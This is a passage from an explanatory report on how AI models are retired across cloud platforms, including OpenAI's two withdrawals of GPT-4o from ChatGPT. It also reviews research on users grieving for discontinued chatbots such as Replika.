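Microsoft Foundry (part of Microsoft's Azure cloud), Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud each let a business use models from many providers through one account. The platform's name doesn't always show who can turn a model off. Anthropic runs Claude on Microsoft Foundry, so Anthropic's retirement dates apply there. Amazon runs Claude on Bedrock and sets the retirement dates there, but Amazon's cloud also offers a separate Claude service that Anthropic runs. Google Cloud has one Claude service that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages, so two customers of the same cloud can have different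 retirement dates for the same model.

The dates differ by months in these examples from Anthropic, Google Cloud's *Partner model deprecations* and Amazon Web Services' (AWS) *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. AWS runs Bedrock, where dates vary by region, and the table gives the latest.

| Model | Anthropic's API | Google Cloud (Google-managed) | Amazon Bedrock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Jan 5, 2026 | Aug 1, 2025 | Not listed |
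| Claude 3 Sonnet | Jul 21, 2025 | Not listed | Nov 27, 2026 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Oct 28, 2025 | Feb 19, 2026 | Nov 13, 2026 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 19, 2026 | May 11, 2026 | Nov 13, 2026 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Apr 20, 2026 | Aug 23, 2026 | Nov 27, 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jun 15, 2026 | Not listed | Oct 14, 2026 |

Platforms usually keep a model available longer than its provider does. Some Bedrock customers could use Claude 3 Sonnet for 16 months after Anthropic retired it. But a platform can withdraw a model first, as Google Cloud did with Claude 3 Opus.

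Two notice rules can apply to one decision, as they did with Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic deprecated the model on April 14, 2026, and AWS gave it "legacy" status, its equivalent of deprecation, on the same day. Anthropic's customers had 62 days to leave, but AWS promised at least six months for models of that generation, so its customers had until October 14. After three months of legacy status, the model's provider can raise the price AWS customers pay, which gives Anthropic some influence over how quickly they leave a service it doesn't operate.

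AWS hasn't always given six months' notice. In October 2026 it moved several old Claude models to legacy status in parts of Asia, Europe, Canada and South America, with final dates only 31 to 43 days later. Anthropic had already retired all of them on its own API.

A customer who wants more time can look for a platform with a later retirement date, but has to start using the model there before it is deprecated. Google Cloud limits deprecated models to existing customers. AWS does the same with legacy models, and may cut off existing customers who haven't used one for 15 days.

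### Azure's calendar for GPT-4o

Azure sells OpenAI's models under several *deployment types*, and the retirement date for GPT-4o depended on the type and on which of three snapshots the customer used. A Standard deployment processes requests in one region, Data Zone Standard keeps them within a larger area, and Global Standard can send them anywhere. A Provisioned deployment reserves capacity for one customer.

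The table combines the dates Microsoft had published by June 2026 with a breakdown by deployment type from Kore.ai's *Generative AI and LLM Updates*, a notice to users of its chatbot-building platform. The last row gives OpenAI's date for comparison.

| Where GPT-4o runs | Snapshot | Retirement date | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Standard | May and August 2024 | Mar 31, 2026 | Automatic upgrade to GPT-5.1 |
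| Azure Standard | November 2024 | Oct 1, 2026 | Automatic upgrade to GPT-5.1 |
| Azure Global and Data Zone Standard | All three | Oct 1, 2026 | Automatic upgrade to GPT-5.1 |
| Azure Provisioned | All three | Oct 1, 2026 | Requests fail unless the customer has migrated |
| Azure Government | November 2024 | Oct 1, 2026 | The replacement is GPT-4.1 |
| Azure, fine-tuned versions | August 2024 | Oct 1, 2027 | Requests fail |
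| OpenAI's API, including fine-tuned versions | August and November 2024 | Jan 14, 2027 | Requests fail |

Microsoft may have postponed the October date. Core42, which resells access to models, gave April 14, 2027, for the November snapshot in its *Model Deprecations and Retirements*. Synthflow, whose product runs on other companies' models, gave the same day in its *Model deprecation dates* for GPT-4.1, which Microsoft had planned to retire in October 2026. If both lists reflect Azure's current schedule, Azure will keep GPT-4o three months longer than OpenAI, rather than dropping it three and a half months before OpenAI, as it would have under the June schedule.

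Microsoft tells customers that retirement dates "aren't extendable", but this seems to mean only that it won't make exceptions for individual customers. It has probably moved dates for everyone more than once. In *Azure OpenAI is prematurely cutting off support for Sora 2 too early*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complained that Azure planned to drop the video model Sora 2 on June 6, 2026, although OpenAI would keep it until September 24. Microsoft's June schedule gave later dates, July 15 for the older version and September 15 for the newer one. It isn't clear whether complaints influenced the change.

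Fine-tuned models show why a platform might want to keep a model that its provider is abandoning. In February 2026, Microsoft told existing customers that they could keep training their own versions of GPT-4o, and advertised Foundry as the only place to do it (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Hundreds of customers were using such versions, and they can run them for more than eight months after OpenAI shuts down its own. This is convenient for customers, but it means a platform can gain business by keeping an old model. If a provider and a platform disagreed about how dangerous a model was, the platform would have a financial reason to judge it less dangerous.

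### What happens in an automatic upgrade?

Suppose a bank's complaints tool uses GPT-4o through a Standard deployment on Azure. The tool sends its requests to a deployment name the bank chose, such as "complaints". On the upgrade date, Microsoft connects that name to GPT-5.1. The bank's code and prompts stay the same, but a model the bank may never have tested now answers its customers.

The tool might fail at once, because GPT-5.1 returns an error for any request that includes "max_tokens", an old setting that limits the length of an answer. Kore.ai told customers who had written their own prompts to replace the setting immediately. Customers who used its standard setup didn't need to do anything, because Kore.ai managed the connection for them.

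If the requests still work, the tool may have regressed on particular tasks, and the bank may not check, because nothing has visibly broken.

Testing in advance was difficult for customers with Standard deployments. Microsoft aims to make a replacement available in Global Standard about 90 days before a retirement, but GPT-5.1 wasn't available in Standard until Microsoft added it to the eight affected regions as part of the March upgrade. A bank that had to keep customer data in one region could have tried GPT-5.1 elsewhere with invented complaints, but it couldn't have run a full test on real ones in the deployment it would use.

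The replacement also has to work with the other services an application uses. In *Replacement Models for Retired Models supporting Assistant API*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, a customer who had received the retirement notice asked which newer models would work with the Assistants API. The notice listed GPT-5.1 as the replacement but didn't make clear whether it would work with that API.

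Microsoft lets customers with Standard deployments choose when to upgrade: when a new default model becomes available, only when the old model retires, or never. If they choose never, the application stops working on the retirement date. Stopping is worse than upgrading for a tool that drafts emails, but better for an approved medical tool that would need revalidation with a new model. The choice only helps if customers understand it. Kore.ai told customers who had turned automatic updates off that Microsoft would upgrade them anyway after the retirement, which contradicts Microsoft's description of the "never" setting.

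In an emergency, Microsoft could use automatic upgrades to move most customers off a dangerous model without waiting for each of them to act, provided it had a safe replacement ready. It doesn't automatically upgrade Provisioned deployments, so those customers would lose service until they migrated. Bedrock has no automatic migration.

### Can a provider make a platform stop?

Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model early, with less notice, if somebody finds a security or compliance problem. But its policy doesn't oblige it to retire a model when the model's provider asks.

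AWS's *Model lifecycle* comes closest to a public obligation. It covers models launched on Bedrock since September 7, 2026, most of which have a notice period of six months or 45 days. For GPT-6.1 Sol, AWS instead applies OpenAI's own retirement terms, which let OpenAI shorten the notice for safety or compliance. If OpenAI withdrew the model for being dangerous, AWS's customers couldn't claim that AWS had promised them more time.

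This still doesn't prove that OpenAI can order AWS to stop. The policy covers the notice customers can expect, and the contract between the two companies isn't public. None of the three platforms promises in its published retirement policy to stop serving a model when the model's provider tells it to. The private contracts may well include that promise, because a provider would want it and a platform has little to gain from serving a model known to be dangerous. But outsiders can't check whether they do, how fast the platform would have to act, or who decides whether a danger is serious enough.

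### Reserved capacity and resold models

Customers who reserve capacity don't get the model's weights, so the provider or platform can still switch the model off. Microsoft says that on Azure, the replacement usually becomes available for Provisioned deployments only about 30 days before the old model retires. Switching takes 20 to 30 minutes, with no downtime, which leaves most of that time for testing.

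Some customers can keep a model after its public retirement. AWS lets customers arrange this privately with the model's provider, and OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity after a shutdown date. These arrangements don't appear on public schedules, so a provider that found a flaw in a retired model would need its own record of who was still using it.

Many people use models through another company's product and have no contract with the model's provider. The product's maker can drop a model early but usually can't keep it longer than its supplier does. Synthflow warns customers that it may remove models before the listed dates, and that suppliers may change those dates without notice. Different dates may apply to customers who connect their own OpenAI or Azure account. If OpenAI withdrew a model, it might have to warn Azure, which would have to warn Synthflow, which would have to warn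 its business customers.

A licensee with its own copy of the weights can keep the model running until its licence ends, and the provider might have to go to court if the licensee refused to stop.

### Private and disconnected installations

Separating a government's or company's systems from the public cloud doesn't by itself remove the operator's control over the models on them. Microsoft runs Azure Government and can retire models there, though on a different schedule. It plans to keep GPT-4.1 there until October 14, 2027, nine months after OpenAI's own shutdown. Microsoft also recommends GPT-4.1 as the replacement for GPT-4o, so an agency that follows this advice will move between two models that OpenAI is shutting down on the same date. If a replacement reaches the government cloud less than 30 days before a retirement, Microsoft delays the retirement so that agencies have at least 30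 days with both models.

The provider has much less control if the customer or a contractor runs the model on a network the provider can't reach, as with Claude on the US military's classified systems. If the provider discovers a flaw, it can warn the customer, refuse to supply new versions and enforce its rights under the contract, but the customer decides whether to turn the model off.

### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

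Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without contacting the provider, so the provider can't withdraw it by refusing requests. Deleting the provider's original files doesn't affect the copies. A licence may let the provider sue someone who keeps using the model, but the provider would first have to find them, and a person using the model for crime is unlikely to obey a licence.

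Removing the official download can still slow the model's spread, especially if the provider acts before many people have it. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released the weights of WizardLM-2 and took them down soon afterward because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. But people who already had the files uploaded them elsewhere, and the model remained available.

A company can remove a model from one service and still offer it elsewhere, as Google did with Gemma, another family of downloadable models. In October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had generated false criminal allegations against her. Google removed it from AI Studio, a website where developers try out models, but kept it available through the API, VentureBeat reported. Google said that it had never meant Gemma for consumers, and that non-developers had been asking it factual questions.

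Senator Blackburn objected that this did nothing about the copies that developers had already built into hundreds of applications. In a letter, she told Google to shut its models down until it could control them (quoted in Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability*, 2025). Google could have shut down the models it hosts, but not downloaded copies of Gemma. It didn't try to recall those copies, so the case doesn't show how many other companies would remove theirs if a determined provider asked.

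Google later seems to have stopped serving Gemma 3 through its own API as well. Users reported in *Gemma 3 API not working*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that requests for the model returned a "not found" error while Gemma 4 still worked. A mid-sized version of Gemma 3 that they could no longer reach through Google is due to stay on Amazon Bedrock until March 30, 2027, and anyone who downloaded it can keep using it after that.

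## What happened when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o?

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice. On August 7, 2025, it removed the model without notice, then restored it for paying users within days because so many people complained. On February 13, 2026, it removed GPT-4o after 15 days' notice and did not restore it despite protests. OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself, so it didn't need another company's cooperation, and the main obstacle was opposition from its own users.

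### August 2025

GPT-4o came out on May 13, 2024, and was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. By Wu's count, only the original model had been the default for as long. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed seven other models. Paying users could choose between versions of GPT-5, but not older models.

*The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reports that the old models disappeared from ChatGPT as soon as an account received GPT-5. Old conversations reopened in the closest GPT-5 equivalent. The API didn't change, so businesses that had built software on GPT-4o could keep using it.

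OpenAI wanted to make ChatGPT simpler. Its menu listed models with names like GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini, and many users never changed the default. GPT-5 was supposed to make the choice unnecessary by switching automatically between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length. According to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, the company assumed that nearly everyone would be happy with the upgrade. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

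GPT-5's automatic switching broke for part of the first day, which made the model seem "way dumber", OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a comment quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back online after users melt down*. When Altman took questions on Reddit, complaints about the new model filled the thread. Some people had lost a way of working, and others felt they had lost a friend. One post accusing OpenAI of a bait-and-switch got 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

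Altman gave way on August 8, the day after the launch, and said $20-a-month Plus subscribers would get GPT-4o back. He said OpenAI would watch how much they used it before deciding how long to keep it. At first, subscribers had to turn on a setting to see it. On August 12, OpenAI put it back in every paying user's menu by default, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*. Free users didn't get it back.

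Altman also promised "plenty of notice" before removing GPT-4o again. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told The Verge that users would get a warning "just like we do in the API" (reproduced in techyes' *Chatgpt 4o gpt 5 model backlash replacement*). Neither promised to keep the model permanently or said how many days' notice users would get at minimum.

### Between the two removals

From September 2025, choosing GPT-4o no longer guaranteed an answer from GPT-4o. OpenAI announced on September 2 that it would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Many users seem to have noticed only later that month, and on September 27 Turley confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models mid-conversation. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that from October 3 these conversations went to an updated version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained to recognize distress.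 ChatGPT told users which model was active only if they asked.

In late October, Altman held a livestreamed question session, and questions about GPT-4o outnumbered all others. He said that some users loved the model and that it was causing others "harm that they really didn't want". He still promised that paying adults could keep it, at least for now, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report.

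### February 2026

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. It had already announced that GPT-5 would go the same day. OpenAI gave two main reasons for retiring GPT-4o. It had built what people liked about the model into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust qualities such as warmth and enthusiasm. Most people had also moved to GPT-5.2, and the share of users who used GPT-4o on a given day had fallen to 0.1%. OpenAI added that retiring old models would let it concentrate on the ones most people used.

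Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o until April 3 in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up with their own instructions. That gave them 64 days from the announcement.

Everyone else got 15 days' notice, which was more than in August but hardly plenty. OpenAI had given developers 91 days' notice that it would remove ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o from the API. After the August backlash, Platformer had argued that people deserve at least several months to switch models, unless there is a risk of catastrophic harm.

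OpenAI has since given some ChatGPT users more notice. On May 28, 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4.5 in 30 days and o3 in 90.

### What exactly did OpenAI retire?

Several products share the name GPT-4o, and they closed on different dates.

| Product | What it is | End of access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | An option in the menu | Feb 13, 2026 (Apr 3 in business customers' custom GPTs) |
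| chatgpt-4o-latest | An API alias for the version that ChatGPT was using | Feb 17, 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | The original API snapshot | Oct 23, 2026 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Later API snapshots | Jan 14, 2027 |

Press coverage sometimes confused the removal of the alias with the end of all API access to GPT-4o. VentureBeat's November 2025 headline, *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, referred only to the alias. Developers could still use the dated snapshots, and OpenAI didn't announce the end of the last two until October 2026. Some software requests plain "gpt-4o" instead of a dated snapshot. OpenAI's notice didn't list that name separately, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) sensibly advises developers to assume that it will stop working on the same day.

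The alias mattered to users who were attached to GPT-4o. OpenAI kept changing GPT-4o in ChatGPT after November 2024, and in March 2025 it said it planned to release the improved version as a dated snapshot. Wu found that OpenAI had still not done so by August 2026. Customers therefore lost the 2025 version when the alias closed, even though older versions were still on sale. An attached user who moved to the API to keep talking to GPT-4o would have found a model from 2024, which might not have felt the same.

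ChatGPT's voice and image features also continued. They use models similar to GPT-4o, but OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that these models are separate from the retired text model.

### How many people is 0.1%?

OpenAI didn't say how many people made up the 0.1%. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimated about 100,000, assuming 100 million daily users. ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* estimated 800,000 from OpenAI's figure of 800 million weekly users.

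The lower estimate is too low if the weekly figure is right. Even if each of the 800 million weekly users opened ChatGPT on only one day a week, it would average about 114 million users a day (800 million / 7). If they opened it on three or four days a week on average, it would have about 340 to 460 million daily users, and 0.1% of them would be 340,000 to 460,000 people. This fits the Wall Street Journal's description of "hundreds of thousands". The higher estimate of 800,000 would be right only if OpenAI meant 0.1% of weekly users, or if nearly all weekly users opened ChatGPT daily.

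Even a correct count would understate how many people wanted GPT-4o. Free users couldn't choose it, and paying users had to select it from a submenu for each new chat. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. Someone who used GPT-4o only on weekends wouldn't appear in a weekday's figure. But some of the people who chose GPT-4o probably weren't attached to it and just preferred it for a particular task.

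### Comparing the two removals

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | 15 days; 64 for custom GPTs on business plans |
| Replacement | GPT-5, with faulty automatic switching on the first day | GPT-5.2, with adjustable tone and warmth |
| People affected | Most users, since GPT-4o was the default | 0.1% of users each day |
| Protest | Mainly complaints on Reddit and X, within hours | Petitions, posts on X and a vigil, over several weeks |
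| Outcome | OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users | The removal stood |

It isn't clear whether the protest in August 2025 or the one in February 2026 was larger. Activity in Wu's collection of #keep4o posts peaked in February, but the hashtag was new in August, and much of the August protest took place on Reddit, which Wu didn't study. Platformer described the August backlash as the largest in OpenAI's history up to then.

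The February campaign was intense but came from relatively few people. Over eight months, Wu collected posts from 6,270 accounts, with an average of almost ten posts per account. By early February, over half a dozen petitions had a total of more than 20,000 signers. When Altman appeared on a podcast a week before the shutdown, a host said that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat.

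The campaign continued after it failed to stop the withdrawal. On February 28, just over thirty people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters with hundreds of paper cranes. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to release the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least to promise not to delete them. OpenAI hadn't responded by October 11, when the main petition had 23,930 signatures, according to 量子位's Chinese news report *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026).

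Users have also objected to the loss of later models. In November 2026 OpenAI set a date for retiring GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT, less than five months after introducing GPT-5.6 Sol there. Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that some users complained that GPT-6.2, the replacement for GPT-5.6, was worse.

### Why did OpenAI reverse only the August removal?

OpenAI has been fairly open about why it reversed course in August. Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much people valued things about GPT-4o, even though GPT-5 was better in most ways. He called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that people used in their work. Turley called not keeping GPT-4o for a transitional period "a miss", according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to keep 4o model after user backlash* (2025). In January, OpenAI added that some subscribers had needed more time to move tasks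 such as creative brainstorming, and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

OpenAI said it could retire the model in February because newer models had met those needs and few people still used it. Concern about harm may have been another reason, though OpenAI didn't mention it in its announcement. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that GPT-4o's potential for harm was hard to contain and that they preferred to move users to safer models. Around the same time, a California judge consolidated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides, breakdowns and other harm involving ChatGPT users. Lawyers for the plaintiffs said their cases had pushed the company to act, though they have an interest in claiming credit.

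Other circumstances may also explain why OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August but not in February, though OpenAI hasn't confirmed this. In August, people attached to the model were complaining alongside people annoyed by a faulty launch, so OpenAI faced anger from much of its user base. Restoring the model was also easy because OpenAI was still running it for API customers. By February, the launch problems were over, and attached users were protesting largely alone.

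The August compromise probably made the February removal easier too. OpenAI had said it would watch usage, but it had also made GPT-4o unavailable to free users and less convenient for everyone else, so low usage was partly a result of its own choices. Still, low usage meant a second removal would disrupt far fewer people.

OpenAI was also better prepared in February. Staff had planned how to announce the retirement respectfully, and the company published a help page acknowledging that people might feel frustrated or disappointed. The notice was short, but it meant users could no longer complain that GPT-4o had vanished overnight. They still demanded that OpenAI keep the model, which it couldn't do without abandoning the retirement.

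Usage fell, the replacements improved and the lawsuits accumulated over the same six months, so it is impossible to tell which mattered most. If OpenAI had said in August that it was removing GPT-4o because it was dangerous, it might have kept the model withdrawn despite the complaints. But its stated reason was to simplify the menu, a goal it could easily give up.

The case suggests that attachment can delay the removal of a model with a known problem. Altman acknowledged in October that GPT-4o was harming some users, but OpenAI kept it in ChatGPT for another three and a half months. In the meantime, OpenAI had reduced the risk by sending sensitive conversations to other models, and it may have wanted to finish improving the replacements, so attachment may not have been the only cause of the delay. The February removal also didn't cut off every user, because the model was still available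 through the API, where Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that some users were building their own versions of it.

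## Why do some users grieve for a model and defend it?

Some users grieve for a model because they know it as a particular character and its replacement behaves differently. Many defend the old model in public because they can't move it to another company. Researchers have described this grief in detail, first among users of companion apps and then among users of GPT-4o, but they know much less about how common it is or how long it lasts.

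### How people become attached to a chatbot

People usually become attached to a chatbot gradually. Someone mentions a bad day, gets a sympathetic answer, and next time reveals something more private. Psychologists call revealing private things *self-disclosure*, and it deepens friendships between people too. Wu cites a 12-week study of 25 users of Replika, an app that provides an artificial friend or partner. Their relationships with the chatbot generally grew through continued conversation, though users differed a lot in how they opened up. In earlier interviews with 18 Replika users, it mattered that the chatbot seemed accepting and nonjudgmental.

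Jaime Banks, who studies people's relationships with chatbots, told Syracuse University that these often form the way human relationships do, but a little faster. This may be partly because a chatbot answers immediately at any hour.

Loneliness and distress also play a part. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reviews research suggesting that people become attached to a chatbot when they are distressed, lack human company and find its answers encouraging. The paper draws on *attachment theory*, which holds that people turn to a protective figure when distressed and suffer when they lose one.

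A relationship also needs a stable persona, so that the user knows roughly how the chatbot will respond. Over months, the user builds up a shared history of jokes, projects and confidences with it. In Wu's collection of #keep4o posts, 2,597 gave personal support or shared history as a reason to keep GPT-4o, and 63% of those also mentioned trust or the relationship itself. The relationship had often grown out of using the model as a convenient way of working.

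### Why a successor can feel like a stranger

When a company replaces a model, the chatbot's warmth, humor and willingness to play along may change even if the app, the old conversations and the name a user gave it stay the same. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting sense of loss *identity discontinuity*. It cites evidence that people judge whether someone is still the same person mainly by moral character and personality, and less by memory. Families of people with neurodegenerative diseases make similar judgments. If users judge chatbots this way, they may feel that their companion has been replaced even when the provider carries over every saved memory.

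*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a GPT-4o user who wrote of a chatbot named Rui, "Without the 40, he's not Rui". Another user, quoted in Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, found GPT-5 smarter but colder. Better benchmark scores don't address these complaints, because the users weren't asking for a more capable model.

A successor in the same app can also make it harder for users to accept that anything has ended. Poonsiriwong and colleagues compare this to *ambiguous loss*, a term from grief psychology for losing someone who is neither fully present nor fully gone. In posts from five Reddit communities, they found that users who thought a change was reversible got stuck trying to fix it, while those who had ended the relationship themselves showed more signs of closure.

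### Replika's change of personality

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play for users worldwide. Companions that had flirted with users the day before now replied "let's change the subject". Users described heartbreak and sudden rejection, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

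De Freitas and colleagues analyzed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the removal to 141 a day after it, while positive posts rose from about 24 to 60. The share of negative posts didn't rise in the same weeks of 2022, or after a different Replika update later in 2023, so the removal very probably caused the reaction.

A later review, *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, reports that the effect lasted close to a month. But the data ended 25 days after the change, on February 28, so the effect may have lasted much longer.

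De Freitas and colleagues also asked 120 Replika users to imagine losing various things forever and rate their reactions from 0 to 100. Users expected to be about as disappointed to lose their favorite app as their Replika (75 for each). They expected to mourn the Replika much more than a favorite brand (64 against 47), though less than a pet (75). Mourning therefore seems to be a separate reaction, not just a strong form of disappointment. The participants came from Replika's official online communities, where the company's chief executive helped post the survey, so they were probably more devoted than most users.

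In a comparison described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the reaction to Replika's change resembled bereavement more than the reaction to GPT-5 did, with more sadness and more signs of poor mental health. This makes sense, because roughly half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion, while ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool. But in both groups, users who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to want the old version back.

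Replika had removed erotic role-play because of a regulator's concern about children. On March 24, seven weeks after the removal, it let users who had joined before February return to their original companions, including the erotic role-play. De Freitas and colleagues present this partial reversal as a response to the outcry from attached users.

### Soulmate, Character.AI and the loss of a whole service

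Soulmate, another companion app, closed later in 2023. Scientific American reported that users had a few days' notice, which gave them time to say goodbye. For *Deletion, departure, death* (2024), Banks collected written answers from 58 users in the days before and after the shutdown. Some were only disappointed, but most described the loss as a metaphorical or literal death. Most coped by recording their companion's personality so they could recreate it on another platform.

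In the study, users' responses to losing an AI companion depended on what they thought it was. Those who thought of it as an idea or a set of data could try to "reincarnate" it elsewhere, while those who thought it existed only in the app grieved for something they could not recover. With only 58 volunteers, the study can show that these reactions exist but not how common each is.

Character.AI, where users talk to many invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the winning bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, will keep the service running and that users will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. A court is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

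Keeping these relationships going means giving a new owner some very private conversations. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that forty-two state attorneys general tried to block the sale over children's privacy. They say the data covers more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. Character.AI now says it won't transfer the accounts or data of anyone under 18.

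That protects minors' privacy but also ends whatever access they still had. Character.AI had already barred them from open-ended chat in late 2025, after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. Poonsiriwong and colleagues call the ban much needed, but report that some users described it as "absolute hell". Adults could lose their companions after the sale, even if every account survives. The buyer is acquiring Character.AI's models, but the announcement includes no promise to keep using them.

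In China, rules meant to protect users from emotional dependence ended some companion services. The rules took effect on July 15, 2026, and banned services that "induce emotional dependence or harm real-life relationships", Sixth Tone reports. Alibaba's Qwen removed its companion features that day. ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to a sister app before it deleted them. The rules caused a loss for users like Li, who had a bond with a character from a video game and saw him as a complete person with emotions and hidden vulnerabilities.

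### What GPT-4o's defenders wrote

Lai studied 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts from 381 accounts on X, published over nine days around the first removal of GPT-4o. Two researchers read every post and found that about 13% showed instrumental dependence, 27% showed relational attachment and 6% showed both. One person who used GPT-4o as a creative partner called its sudden loss a huge blow to business. Another was "in full grief mode" and wished they could have said goodbye.

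Lai also tested whether anger about losing a choice went with a particular kind of protest, using keyword lists to find posts that explicitly described a loss of choice, posts about users' rights, and posts expressing grief or betrayal.

| | Explicitly described lost choice (72 posts) | Other posts (1,410) | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked about rights | 30.6% | 14.9% | 2.05 (1.42 to 2.97) |
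| Expressed grief or betrayal | 15.3% | 13.6% | 1.12 (0.64 to 1.96) |

The *risk ratio* is the first percentage divided by the second. Posts that explicitly described lost choice were about twice as likely to mention rights, but showed no clear difference in grief.

The finding about rights rests on only 72 posts that explicitly complained about lost choice. Among the 31 that used the most coercive language, such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% talked about rights. Among the other 41, only 14.6% did, which is no more than in posts without an explicit complaint about lost choice. Some overlap is also unsurprising, because complaining about a lost choice is similar to claiming a right to choose. Lai concludes that taking away users' choice turned private grievances into a collective protest, which is plausible but only modestly supported by these numbers. If Lai is right, giving users more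 choice might reduce the protests about rights without easing grief much.

Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts. Of these, 57,419 were clear enough to classify, and 22,879 gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. Each post could count toward two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and relational continuity | 37% |
| Style and quality of its responses | 31% |
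| Users' rights and the legitimacy of the decision | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25% |
| Personal support and shared history | 11% |

Wu's 37% is a share of only the posts that gave a reason, so it doesn't mean that attachment had grown since the nine days Lai studied. Trust and relational continuity made up about 15% of all the posts Wu could classify.

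Defenders made a specific demand in 27,560 posts. In 46% of these, they wanted OpenAI to explain itself, respond to users or take responsibility, and in 42% they asked for access to GPT-4o. Only 1% of the posts sought compensation or another specific remedy. A provider could therefore meet some of the demands without keeping the model, although that might not satisfy the people who made them.

Wu's percentages are approximate because an AI model, GPT-4o mini, classified the posts. So far, Wu has checked the classification of reasons, but not of demands, using 200 posts, five models and one human researcher. The researcher's agreement with the majority of the models was moderate for trust and relational continuity (a kappa of 0.62).

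Some people defend a model for practical reasons that are hard to separate from attachment. In sd-research's *GPT 4o Accessibility Impacts Report*, 236 of 362 GPT-4o users with disabilities or health conditions described the model as a significant or essential accessibility aid. The survey is preliminary, and the people who relied most on the model had the most reason to answer it. But a user who relies on a model this way could lose both a companion and a means of coping with daily life when it is retired.

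### Did Japanese users grieve more?

*The GPT-4o Shock* (Naito, 2025) compared 74 Japanese posts with 76 English ones from August 8 and 9, 2025. More than 90% came from X, and the rest from Reddit and YouTube. Naito counted a post as showing attachment if it described GPT-4o as something like a friend or partner, or gave it a personality and expressed feelings about losing it. 78% of the Japanese posts showed attachment, compared with 38% of the English ones. The English posts contained more jokes, insults and criticism of OpenAI.

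Naito attributes the difference to culture, arguing that Japanese people tend to define themselves more through relationships and English speakers more as independent individuals. But Naito didn't measure how the posters saw themselves. Different kinds of people may have been posting in each language, or Japanese users may be more willing to write about such feelings on X.

The classification is also less certain than the study's reported kappa of 0.82 suggests. Naito and an AI model classified the 150 posts separately and disagreed on 27, which Naito then settled. The 0.82 is the raw rate of agreement, and after allowing for agreement by chance, kappa would be about 0.7. The gap between the languages is probably too large to be just a classification error, but it describes only these 150 posts, not Japanese- and English-speaking users in general.

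Naito argues that users' attachment to a model shortens the period in which a provider or regulator can easily change it. This is a case of Collingridge's dilemma, in which a technology's harms become clear only once it is hard to change, and affection is one reason change is hard. The posts are consistent with this argument but don't test it, because the users were reacting to a product upgrade, not to a warning that GPT-4o was dangerous.

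### Why protest instead of leaving?

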